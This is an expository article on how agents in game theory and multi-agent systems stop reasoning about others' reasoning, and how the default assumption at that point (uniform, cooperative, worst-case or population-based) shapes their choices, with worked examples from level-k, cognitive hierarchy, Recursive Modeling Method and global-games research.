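# Default assumptions about other agents when strategic reasoning stops

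## Why reasoning about other agents has to stop somewhere

When the result of a choice depends on what someone else chooses, a decision-maker has to predict the other's choice. If the other is making predictions too, each prediction depends on a further one, with no natural end. Game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, deals with this regress, as does research on multi-agent systems, which builds software that acts alongside other software and people. In practice, an agent reasons through some number of steps about what the other expects, called its depth of reasoning, and then stops. It still needs a default assumption, or default, which is how it expects the other to behave once it no longer models the other's reasoning.

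### Buying a pump from a stranger

Suppose a purchasing agent, which is a program, must buy one pump for a factory from a selling agent it has never dealt with. The pump is worth 110 dollars to the factory and costs the seller 60 to supply. The buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed ask, each either 70 or 80. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the sale goes through at the midpoint of the two. Otherwise there is no sale and neither side gains anything. We assume for now that both agents know these figures. The table gives the buyer's gain first and the seller's second.

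| | Seller asks 70 | Seller asks 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer bids 70** | 40, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer bids 80** | 35, 15 | 30, 20 |

The buyer does best to bid 70 against an ask of 70 and 80 against an ask of 80, so it has to predict the ask. The seller also wants to match, because it earns more by asking 80 if the bid is 80 but must ask 70 to sell at all if the bid is 70. Its ask therefore depends on what it expects the buyer to bid, which depends on what it thinks the buyer expects it to ask. After three steps, the buyer has a model of the seller's model of the buyer's model of the seller, but still has no reason to prefer one bid to the other.

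The table is a payoff matrix, which lists what each agent gets from every combination of actions. A belief is a set of probabilities for what the other agent will do, and a best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. If the buyer thinks the seller will ask 70 with probability q, a bid of 70 is worth 40q on average and a bid of 80 is worth 35q + 30(1 − q), or 30 + 5q. Bidding 70 is better only when q is above six-sevenths, about 86 percent.

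*A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of behaviours in which every agent best responds to all the others at once. The pump sale has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where the buyer and seller both name 70 and one where they both name 80. In a third, the buyer bids 80 two-thirds of the time and the seller asks 70 six-sevenths of the time.

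Exploitability measures how far an agent's payoff can fall below the most it could guarantee itself when its opponent knows its strategy. The buyer can guarantee itself at least 30 by bidding 80, and no other strategy guarantees more. A seller that knows the buyer always bids 70 could ask 80 and leave the buyer with nothing, so always bidding 70 has an exploitability of 30. The seller would give up its own payoff of 10 by doing this, but in a game like two-player poker, where one side's loss is the other's gain, an opponent would benefit from exploiting the agent's strategy.

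### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Economists who study how people play games often describe players by their depth of reasoning. A level-0 agent does not reason about others, and a level-k agent chooses the best response to a level-(k−1) agent. Suppose level-0 agents pick 70 or 80 with equal chance. A level-1 buyer then expects 20 from bidding 70 and 32.5 from bidding 80, so it bids 80. A level-1 seller expects 12.5 from asking 70 and 10 from asking 80, so it asks 70. The level-2 buyer responds to that ask by bidding 70. The level-2 seller responds to the level-1 buyer's bid of 80 by asking 80, so the level-3 buyer bids 80. The buyer's bid continues to alternate between 80 and 70 as the level rises.

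Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a different rule, in which an agent doing k steps of thinking responds to a mix of all the lower steps. The mix follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps in the population. They found that a τ of about 1.5 fits data from many games. At that value, a two-step buyer believes that 40 percent of sellers do no steps and 60 percent do one. It therefore puts the chance of an ask of 70 at 80 percent. Because this is less than six-sevenths, it bids 80, whereas the level-2 buyer bid 70. Buyers who do more than two steps also bid 80.

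Both models need an assumption about how the lowest-level players behave before anyone can compute how the other players behave. Wright and Leyton-Brown give this dependence as a main reason for their work. Camerer and colleagues assume that zero-step players choose uniformly at random, and call this a "placeholder assumption" that later research could relax.

### What ends the nesting

An agent may stop because it knows nothing more. In 1995 the computer scientists Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, argued that this must happen to every real agent. Their Recursive Modeling Method gives an agent a payoff matrix of its own, the matrices it attributes to others, the matrices it thinks they attribute to it, and so on down. At each level the agent can model another in one of three ways:

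- as a rational agent with its own matrix and its own models of others, which continues the nesting;
- as something that does not reason, in the way one predicts that a piece of furniture will stay put;
- by a "No-Information" model, which gives each of the other's n actions probability 1/n.

They argued that an agent cannot in practice acquire infinite information about the world, so its information must run out at some level, where the method uses the No-Information model. The method then works upward from this deepest level to a choice.

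Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also considered letting an agent continue past the last level at which it has information. The agent could treat every possibility at the next level as equally likely, then do the same at each level below that, without end. They observed that these extra levels would contain no information, so cutting them off loses nothing.

The argument's weak point is that a finite statement can have consequences at every level. If two agents hear a public announcement together, each knows it, each knows the other knows it, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee doubted that agents are entitled to assume it, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among machines and people, mentions eye contact as one of the heuristics by which people may achieve it. The 1995 argument therefore looks strong for a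 buyer facing a stranger and weaker for two agents with a shared history. Even if the figures in the pump sale were common knowledge, the buyer could not work out what to bid from that alone.

An agent often runs out of time and computation before it has used everything it knows about other agents. Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, measured the computation required in a pursuit game, where four predators on a grid try to surround a randomly moving prey. A single payoff matrix for one predator has 2,500 entries, and the number of matrices multiplies as the recursion gets deeper.

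| Method | Matrices built, on average | Average turns to trap the prey |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 1 | never captured |
| Two levels | 4 | 23.4 |
| Three levels | 13 | 22.4 |
| Four levels | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective expansion | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| Move closer to the prey, ignoring the others | none | 41.97 |

The selective method nearly matched the four-level search while using about a tenth as many matrices. It opened a deeper model only when the expected gain outweighed the time it would take. The gain was the payoff from the new choice minus the payoff from the old one, both calculated using the newer predictions, so a deeper model that left the choice unchanged had zero gain. Part of the saving depended on a lookup table that the agents used to guess what a deeper search would find. Vidal and Durfee had filled this table beforehand by running the full method to three or four levels on random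 situations.

People seem to make a similar trade-off. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes a rule from the economists Alaoui and Penta, in which a player stops when the effort of another step outweighs the improvement in payoff. In the paper's own model, the player stops when their capacity to process information is used up. In a number-guessing game, Camerer and colleagues estimated that players took roughly twice as many steps when the stakes rose from one dollar to four. Their estimates were also higher for game theorists and students at the California Institute of Technology, for whom an extra step presumably takes less effort. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites evidence that people can follow at least seven levels of beliefs about beliefs, far more than they appear to use in these games.

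Sometimes an agent can stop reasoning because further steps would not change what it does. In the cognitive hierarchy, players at very high steps hold almost the same beliefs as players one step higher, and so make the same choices. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *Impact of higher-order uncertainty*, proved that in games that meet a stability condition, the most that beliefs above order k can change an equilibrium action shrinks exponentially as k grows. A few orders of belief therefore approximate the action well enough in these games. In other games, they found that the higher orders have a very large effect. The level-k buyer of the pump can never stop for this reason, because its bid flips at every step. It has to stop because it runs out of information or time, and the step at which it stops determines its bid.

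### Infinite hierarchies and equilibrium

Game theory's classical answer was to keep the whole infinite hierarchy of expectations and find a compact way to represent it. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed the slow progress of the theory on an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations". In one of his examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each firm has a first-order expectation about its rival's payoffs, a second-order expectation about the rival's first-order expectation, and so on.

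Suppose the buyer of the pump does not know whether the seller's cost is 60 or 75. Harsanyi's solution treats the cost as the result of a lottery, say with equal odds. Only the seller sees the result, but both sides know the odds. The buyer then believes each cost is equally likely, the seller knows that the buyer believes this, and the buyer knows that the seller knows it. The odds also determine every further level of beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi used the term "type" for everything private to a player, namely its payoffs and beliefs.

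Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that the idea is mathematically sound. With S for the possible values of the game's unknown parameters, T for the set of types and n for the number of players, their central relation is

T = the set of all probability distributions on S × T^(n−1).

A type is a belief about the parameters and about the types of the other players. This definition is circular, but they proved that a set satisfying it exists under mild conditions. They also proved that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind. Even with finitely many states, each type has beliefs of every order, because the types refer to one another in a loop. *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) later extended Harsanyi's types to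 players whose reasoning stops at a finite depth.

With the beliefs in place, the usual next step is to look for an equilibrium, but the buyer still needs a default assumption about the seller. The pump sale has three equilibria even when the only uncertainty is about the other side's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces to this difficulty a research programme that tried to add criteria until only the desirable equilibria remained. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee repeat the game theorist Ken Binmore's comparison of choosing among equilibria without asking how the players got there to asking which root of a quadratic equation is the "right" one without knowing where the equation came from. A buyer that expects the seller to play its part in the 70–70 equilibrium is making an assumption about the seller's behaviour that does not come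 from the payoff matrix.

More detail about beliefs does not reliably help either. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where the others are also choosing rationally based on beliefs that meet the same condition. In the pump sale, both prices are rationalizable for both sides. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability*, proved that a small change in a player's beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. Any real agent would know these beliefs about beliefs only approximately, so it could not use them to single out one of several rationalizable actions.

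The other agent may also not be playing an equilibrium. In the number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Camerer and colleagues report that group averages typically fall between 20 and 35, so a newcomer who plays the equilibrium usually loses. But averages move close to 0 when a group plays repeatedly, and in experiments where firms decide whether to enter a market of known size, the number that enter is surprisingly close to the equilibrium on the first try. Equilibrium is a reasonable forecast in some settings, but an agent needs evidence about the other player to know whether it is in one of them.

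### Nesting over time

Most interactions last longer than one sealed bid, and each move reveals something about the agent that made it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced interactive POMDPs, which extend finite nesting to this case. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that plans over time while observing its surroundings imperfectly. In the interactive version, the planning agent is also uncertain about which model describes the other agent. After every observation, it updates its beliefs about the world and the other agent together, including what the other agent has probably seen and concluded.

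In their example, two agents face two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Each can listen for growls, which correctly indicate the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random, so earlier growls are no longer useful to the other agent. Each must therefore also listen for the creak of a door and judge what the other is likely to do.

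If agents model each other's reasoning through unlimited levels of nesting, an agent can only approach the optimal plan in the limit, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define versions in which the nesting ends at a chosen level. At level 0, the agent treats others' actions as noise in the environment. If it considers up to M models at each level, a plan with l levels requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary planning problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Faster hardware allows more levels, but the number is still finite. A perfectly optimal agent would need to model another agent that is modelling it, and they point to impossibility results for this kind of self-reference that are closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

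### Four defaults

Wherever the buyer stops reasoning, it has to assume something about what the seller will do. A uniform default assumes that all the seller's possible actions are equally likely, so the seller asks 70 or 80 with equal chance. A cooperative default assumes that the seller will do its part in an outcome good for both. In one version, the seller asks 70, the price at which a sale happens whatever the buyer bids. A worst-case default assumes that the seller will do whatever hurts the buyer most, which here means asking 80. A population default treats the seller as a random member of a group whose behaviour the buyer has learned from data, such as the asking prices in a few hundred earlier pump sales.

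## How the assumption at the bottom shapes the decision at the top

An agent applies its default assumption at the deepest point of its reasoning, then works back up to its own choice. In some games, a few steps of reasoning remove almost all of the default's effect on that choice, but in others the default determines the choice no matter how many steps follow.

### The Recursive Modeling Method

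In Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's Recursive Modeling Method, an agent's knowledge forms a tree, with the agent's own payoff matrix at the top and its models of other agents below. An intentional model represents a rational agent, and a sub-intentional model represents something that does not reason. Only intentional models have further models beneath them, so every branch ends in either a sub-intentional model or a no-information model, which uses equal probabilities.

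The agent solves the tree upward from these ends, or leaves. At each intentional model, it uses the predictions from the level below to work out the expected payoff of each action open to the other agent, and predicts the best one. If several actions tie, it splits the probability equally among them. If it has more than one model of the same agent, it averages their predictions, weighting each by the chance that the model is correct.

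Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's example has two robotic vehicles, R1 and R2, surveying a dangerous site such as a chemical plant in an emergency. Each can observe from point 1, observe from point 2 or stay put. The view from point 1 is worth 2 and the view from point 2, which is higher, is worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either one observes, but each pays only for its own travel. R1 pays 1 to reach point 1 and 2 to reach point 2, and R2's costs are the other way round. R1's payoffs are:

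| | R2 at point 1 | R2 at point 2 | R2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1 at point 1** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **R1 at point 2** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **R1 stays put** | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The 5, for example, is 2 + 4 for the two views minus R1's travel cost of 1.

Trees stand between R2 and point 2, and R1 thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that R2 can see through them. R1 therefore has two intentional models of R2. Because R1 knows nothing about how R2 models R1, each of the two has a no-information model beneath it.

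If R2 cannot see point 2, it considers only point 1 and staying put, for itself and for R1. Going to point 1 gives R2 0 whatever R1 does, because the trip subtracts as much as the view adds. Staying put gives it 2 if R1 goes to point 1 and 0 if R1 stays put. With R1's actions equally likely, that averages 1, so R2 stays put. If R2 can see point 2, R1 may go to point 1, go to point 2 or stay put. Against those actions, in that order, R2 gets 0, 4 and 0 for going to point 1; 5, 3 and 3 for going to point 2; and 2, 4 and 0 for staying put. With R1's three actions equally likely, the averages are 1.33 for point 1, 3.67 for point 2 and 2 for staying put, so R2 goes to point 2.

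R1 therefore gives R2's three actions the probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and can compute the value of its own:

- point 1: 0 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4
- point 2: 0 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2
- stay put: 0 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4

R1 goes to point 2, because R2 is so unlikely to cover it.

Now suppose R1 drops this model and assumes that R2 will do its part in the outcome with the highest total payoff. In that outcome, R1 is at point 1, R2 is at point 2, and each robot gets 5. R1 therefore switches to point 1. If R2 has not seen point 2 and stays put, R1 gets 1 when it could have had 2. The table compares this cooperative default with the original tree and two other defaults applied directly to R2.

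| What R1 assumes about R2 | Value of point 1 | Value of point 2 | Value of staying put | R1's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original tree | 1.4 | 2 | 0.4 | Point 2 |
| Uniform default | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2 | Point 2 |
| Worst-case default | 1 | 2 | 0 | Point 2 |
| Cooperative default (best joint outcome) | 5 | 2 | 4 | Point 1 |

The default's position in the tree also matters. In the original tree, the uniform default is one level lower, as R2's expectation of R1. Vidal and Durfee note that an agent with reason to think some actions are more likely can use a different distribution there. In this example, no other distribution at that level would change R1's choice, because R1 prefers point 1 only if the chance of R2 going to point 2 is above 25 percent, and in these trees that chance is at most 10 percent whatever R2 expects of R1. R1 would gain more from learning about R2's sensors than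 from thinking harder about R2's expectations.

### When the default fades

In the guessing game, the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins, so each step of reasoning multiplies the default by two-thirds. An agent that starts by assuming the others will average d picks d × (2/3)^k after k steps, if the group is large enough that the agent's own number barely moves the average. A uniform default puts the average at 50. The table adds a population default based on a group that averaged 30, and an extreme default in which everyone picks 100.

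| Steps of reasoning | Default of 30 | Default of 50 | Default of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

After ten steps the default hardly matters, and players can reason their way to 0 without one. Two-thirds of the average can never be more than 66.7, so no player has a reason to choose a higher number. If everyone sees this, no player has a reason to go above 44.4, and so on until only 0 is left.

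People stop much sooner. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) and later experiments found that players differ in how many steps they take. After two steps, a default of 50 still leads to a choice of 22, and a default of 100 to a choice of 44. Group averages are typically 20 to 35, which puts the winning number between about 13 and 23, so an agent that takes two steps from 50 does better than one that takes ten.

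### When the default locks in

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, choosing stag yields 4p on average and choosing hare yields 3, so stag is better only when p is above 75 percent.

Under a uniform default, stag is worth 2, so a level-1 hunter chooses hare. Hunters at every higher level expect hare and choose it too. A worst-case default also leads to hare at every depth, since the other hunter could leave a stag hunter with nothing. A cooperative default assumes the other hunter will do its part in hunting stag together, which leads to stag at every depth. A population default leads to stag only if more than 75 percent of the population hunts stag. If 70 percent do, the agent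 hunts hare even though most of the hunters it might meet would hunt stag.

The default determines the final choice because both players hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Once the reasoning reaches either one, the best response is to stay there. Further steps cannot correct a bad default, and they may make the agent more confident in a choice that still depends entirely on that default.

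### When the answer depends on the depth

A step of reasoning can also reverse the choice made at the step before. In a game from *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023), two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they choose different letters, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Against a uniform default, A is worth 1 on average and B is worth 0.5, so a level-1 player chooses A. A level-2 player expects A and chooses B, a level-3 player expects B and chooses A, and so on.

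Assuming by default that the other player will choose A instead has the same effect as adding one step of reasoning, so odd levels now choose B. Assuming that the other player is cooperative doesn't determine the choice without a further assumption about which of the two good outcomes that player is aiming for.

Two copies of the same agent get nothing in this game if they reason at all, because they choose the same letter. Two players choosing at random would average 0.75 each. Similarly, in the pump sale, a buyer and seller who reason to the same depth trade if that depth is odd and fail to trade if it is even.

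Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee acknowledge that earlier versions of their Recursive Modeling Method used ad hoc devices to escape cyclic reasoning. A no-information model at the bottom ends the cycle, but the decision still depends on the level at which the reasoning stops. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, each player responds to a mix of all the players who take fewer steps, which damps the cycle. With an average of 1.5 steps, one-step players choose A, two-step players choose B, and everyone who takes three or more steps chooses A.

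Cycles also make level-k models hard to test. Goeree and García-Pola point out that some mix of level-1 and level-2 players can match any observed frequency of A. The model makes a testable prediction only if the researcher restricts the mix. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution, for instance, A must appear between 1/2 and 5/8 of the time.

### From a default to an equilibrium

Game theorists have also tried to turn a default into an equilibrium by adjusting it gradually. In *The Tracing Procedure* (1975), Harsanyi assumed that all players start with the same probabilities for what each player will do, which they calculate from the payoffs. They then shift weight from these starting beliefs to one another's current plans. Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, gives a player's payoff at stage t as

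t × (payoff against the others' current plans) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the starting beliefs),

where t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0, each player responds only to the default. At t = 1, the players are back in the original game and their plans form an equilibrium.

Suppose the starting beliefs in the stag hunt are that hunter 1 will choose stag with 90 percent probability and hunter 2 with 60 percent. Hunter 1 expects 2.4 from stag and plans on hare, while hunter 2 expects 3.6 and plans on stag. In a plain chain of best responses, each would switch to match the other at every step, so they would never agree. The tracing procedure avoids this. Because hunter 1 is planning on hare, hunter 2's payoff from stag is 3.6(1 − t), which falls to hare's payoff of 3 at t = 1/6. Hunter 1's payoff from stag is 2.4 + 1.6t, which does not reach 3 until t = 3/8. Hunter 2 therefore switches to hare first,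 and both end up hunting hare.

The default determines which equilibrium the procedure settles on. Harsanyi wrote that the solution "heavily depends" on the starting probabilities. Liu calls the starting beliefs that lead to an equilibrium its source set, and shows that every equilibrium is in its own source set, so a player who starts out expecting everyone to play a given equilibrium stays with it. In the stag hunt, one-twelfth of all possible pairs of starting beliefs lead to both players hunting stag, and almost all the rest lead to both hunting hare.

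Liu's example is a game that pays both players 1 if they both choose their first action, 3 if they both choose their second and nothing otherwise. Its source sets are the same size as those in the stag hunt, but in Liu's game the larger one leads to the better outcome. The tracing procedure favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do, which is not always the one that pays more.

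### When many levels of knowledge are not enough

The default can matter even when an agent knows a lot about the other's beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz show why in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability*, using the economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Two players decide whether to attack. In normal conditions, each player gets 0.4 if both attack, a player who attacks alone loses 0.6, and a player who holds back gets 0. As in the stag hunt, attacking is worthwhile only if the other player is likely enough to join in, here with a probability above 60 percent.

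Conditions are equally likely to be normal or bad, and attacking in bad conditions always loses. Only player 1 sees the conditions. If they are normal, player 1's computer sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

If player 2 has received nothing, either conditions are bad, which happens half the time, or the first message got lost, which happens a quarter of the time. Bad conditions are therefore two-thirds likely, so the chance that player 1 attacks is at most one-third, and player 2 holds back. If player 1 has sent a message and received no reply, it is two-thirds likely that player 2 never got the message and is holding back, so player 1 holds back too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

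If excellent conditions, in which attacking always pays, replace the bad ones, the same reasoning leads every player to attack. In both versions, a player who has sent or received a hundred messages knows that conditions are normal, knows that the other knows it, and so on through a hundred orders. Yet the player attacks in one version and not in the other, because of a possibility that both players have ruled out. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem extends this construction to a wide class of games. Their *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* extends the theorem to repeated games, where a small change in beliefs can single out any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

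The theorem requires every action to be the best choice under some conceivable conditions, whatever the others do. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, objects that the theorem also assumes the players have no information about payoffs, which is unnatural in many settings. If it is common knowledge between two hunters that the payoffs are those of the stag hunt, the e-mail argument cannot begin. Stag and hare both remain reasonable choices, so the hunters still need a default.

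The example also starts with a 50 percent chance of abnormal conditions. Weinstein and Yildiz note that if this chance has to be small, the version in which everyone attacks no longer works, though the version in which everyone holds back does. The cautious equilibrium is therefore harder to dislodge than the one that depends on mutual trust.

### Letting the predictions get noisier

People make mistakes, and they expect others to make them too. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (Goeree and Holt, 2004) builds this into the chain of reasoning. Its players are more likely to choose better actions, but they don't always choose the best one. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an action with expected payoff π is proportional to e^(π/μ), where μ is the amount of noise. When μ is 0, the player always picks the best action, and as μ grows, the choice gets closer to random. The noise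 increases with each further level of "what does the other think I think?", since those guesses are harder to make. Goeree and Holt proved that the process has exactly one outcome.

A default that would otherwise lock in can fade if there is enough noise. In the stag hunt with a cooperative default and the same noise at every level, when the noise parameter μ is 1, the probability of hunting stag is 73 percent after one step and falls to 48, 25 and 12 percent after two, three and four. When μ is 0.2, it stays above 99 percent at every depth. In Goeree and Holt's model, the noise grows without limit at deeper levels, so even a firm belief has no effect on the choice at the top if it is placed deep enough. The model still has a default, because unlimited noise at the deepest levels means that the players in effect start from a uniform one.

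Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) tested this approach with 144 students in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*. In the original game, two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra points. The natural level-0 choice is 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on. In the original game, 77 percent of choices matched levels 1 to 3.

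The experimenters then put the numbers in a row of boxes and gave the bonus for choosing the box just to the left of the other player's. In one arrangement, the boxes ran from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. If the other player takes the 20, the best response is the 11 beside it, which pays 31 with the bonus. Many students chose 19, at the far left, which would take nine levels of reasoning from a level-0 choice of 20. A level-1 player with a uniform default would also choose 19, because every box except the 20 has the same 10 percent chance of earning the bonus and 19 is the largest number among them. Changing the default from 20 to uniform therefore moves a level-1 player's predicted choice from 11 to 19.

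Goeree and colleagues fitted several models to the original game and used them to predict choices in five variations. Noisy introspection scored 81 on a scale where 0 is no better than random guessing and 100 is a perfect match to the overall choice frequencies. Four versions of level-k, in which level-0 players chose either 20 or a random number, scored between 17 and 60. All four did slightly worse than random guessing at predicting what the students said they expected others to do.

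The quantal response equilibrium model scored 79 for choices and slightly outscored noisy introspection on beliefs. Its players also make mistakes, but they predict each other's mistakes correctly on average, so they need no default assumption. Noisy introspection better predicted how often individual students changed their choices. The experiment is good evidence that people expect others to make mistakes, but it reveals little about where their reasoning starts.

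### How far a default can move before the choice changes

A best response to one exact belief may no longer be best if that belief changes slightly. Goeree and García-Pola argue that a chain of best responses built on a single belief is therefore unlikely to give robust predictions. They compared two three-action games in which level-k predicts identical play. In both, level 1 picks one action and all higher levels pick another. Players' average beliefs about their opponents did not differ significantly between the games, but their choices did. The level-1 action was the best response to a much larger range of beliefs in one game than in the other.

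Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, found a similar problem in five versions of a simple two-player game. Level-k, Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium each made the same prediction for all five, but players' choices differed substantially from one version to another. Both papers propose alternatives to the models they criticise, but Goeree also helped develop noisy introspection, so not all the criticism comes from outsiders.

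An agent can check for this kind of fragility by working out what share of its possible beliefs about the other agent would support the same choice. For the buyer of the pump, bidding 80 is best for about 86 percent of the possible probabilities that the seller will ask 70. For a hunter, choosing hare is best for 75 percent of the possible probabilities that the other will choose stag. For R1, going to point 2 is best for five-eighths of all possible beliefs about R2, and going to point 1 is best for three-eighths. Staying put is never R1's only best choice.

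These shares weight every belief equally, which is a uniform assumption about beliefs instead of actions. An agent that knows something about the other agent can check only the beliefs that fit what it knows. R1 knows about the trees, so it only has to consider beliefs in which R2 goes to point 2 at most 10 percent of the time, and point 2 is R1's best choice under all of them.

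## Assuming the others act at random

Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model and the Recursive Modeling Method both start from the uniform default, under which all of the other agent's actions are equally likely.

### The principle of indifference

Under the principle of indifference, an agent should give possibilities equal probabilities when it has no reason to think one likelier than another. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use its older name, the "principle of insufficient reason", and trace it to the mathematician Laplace. An agent that knows nothing about a stranger has no reason to favour any of the stranger's actions, so it should give them all equal probabilities.

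Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that a uniform default is also practical. It assumes very little about any particular partner, so designers who have never communicated can all start from it. If they all know this is the starting point, level-k reasoning should in principle lead their agents to compatible behaviour.

One objection is that the probabilities depend on how the agent lists the other agent's actions. Suppose the buyer of the pump can make a single offer of 70, which would gain it 40 if accepted, or go to another supplier and gain 15 for certain. If the seller's actions are "accept" and "reject", acceptance has a probability of 1/2. The offer is worth 20, so the buyer makes it. Now suppose the buyer lists two kinds of rejection, "reject and keep talking" and "reject and leave", which are worth the same to the buyer.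 The probability of acceptance falls to 1/3, the offer is worth only 13.3, and the buyer goes elsewhere, even though nothing about the seller has changed. The buyer could choose the list that best reflects how the seller makes decisions, but it would then need to know something about the seller.

A uniform default also gives weight to actions that no one would take. In the sealed-bid version of the pump sale, suppose the seller can ask any multiple of 10 from 10 to 80, while the buyer still bids 70 or 80. An ask of 60 or less is always worse for the seller than an ask of 70, because both lead to a sale and the lower ask brings a lower price. With these six low asks included, the uniform default puts the chance of an ask of 70 or less at seven-eighths. Bidding 80 instead of 70 costs the buyer 5 when the ask is 70 or less and gains it 30 when the ask is 80, so including the six asks makes the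 buyer switch its bid from 80 to 70.

The buyer could rule out these asks before applying the default, but it would have to know that the seller prefers a higher price and will act on that preference, which is already a step of reasoning about the seller. People's level-0 choices also don't look uniform, which is one reason to learn a default from data instead.

### Treating only interchangeable actions as equally likely

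A narrower rule is to give equal probabilities only to actions that are interchangeable in the game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent that assumes its partner is equally likely to pull any lever expects 0.1 from each of the nine levers and 0.09 from the tenth, so it pulls one of the nine. Two such agents match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

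Researchers usually train cooperating agents through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. In the lever game, self-play agents learn to pull the same 1-point lever as their training partner. They earn a perfect score of 1 with that partner (their self-play score) but a very low score with agents from separate training runs (their cross-play score), because different runs settle on different levers. Researchers use cross-play to study zero-shot coordination, where agents that never trained together must cooperate at their first meeting.

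Other-Play changes what the agent tries to maximise during training. If J is the team's expected reward, self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest J(π¹, π²). Other-Play looks for the highest average of

J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. A relabelling can turn any 1-point lever into any other, so aiming for one of them earns 1/9. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so aiming for it earns 0.9.

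Splitting an action can still change the answer, but here the change is justified. If there were two 0.9 levers, aiming for them would earn only 0.45 on average, because the partners could pick different ones. The main drawback of Other-Play is that someone has to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. It also doesn't prevent arbitrary conventions that don't depend on interchangeable labels.

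### Uniform beliefs about how many others will join in

In a large group, an agent may care more about how many others act than about what each one does. Suppose a project needs 70 of 100 other people to take part. A uniform default over actions treats each person as tossing a coin, so about 50 would join, and the chance of reaching 70 is less than 1 in 10,000. If the agent instead treats every turnout from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the chance is about 30 percent. An agent that gives up 0.2 to take part and gains 1 if the project succeeds should stay out under the first assumption and join under the second.

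Morris and Shin show that the uniform belief about turnout has a much better justification than ignorance. They study global games, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private reading of conditions that affect everyone. In their main example, a large number of players decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays

θ − 1 + l,

where θ measures how good conditions are and l is the share of the others who invest. If everyone knew θ and it was between 0 and 1, there would be one equilibrium where everyone invests and another where no one does.

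Suppose instead that each player sees only a reading x, which is θ plus random noise. A player with a reading below 0 stays out even if everyone else will invest. A player whose reading is just above 0 knows that many others probably have readings below 0 and will stay out, so they stay out too. The same argument applies to slightly higher readings. Players with readings above 1 invest whatever the others do, so players just below 1 expect many others to invest and do the same. The two boundaries meet at 1/2, so players invest if their reading is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below. This result holds however small the noise is.

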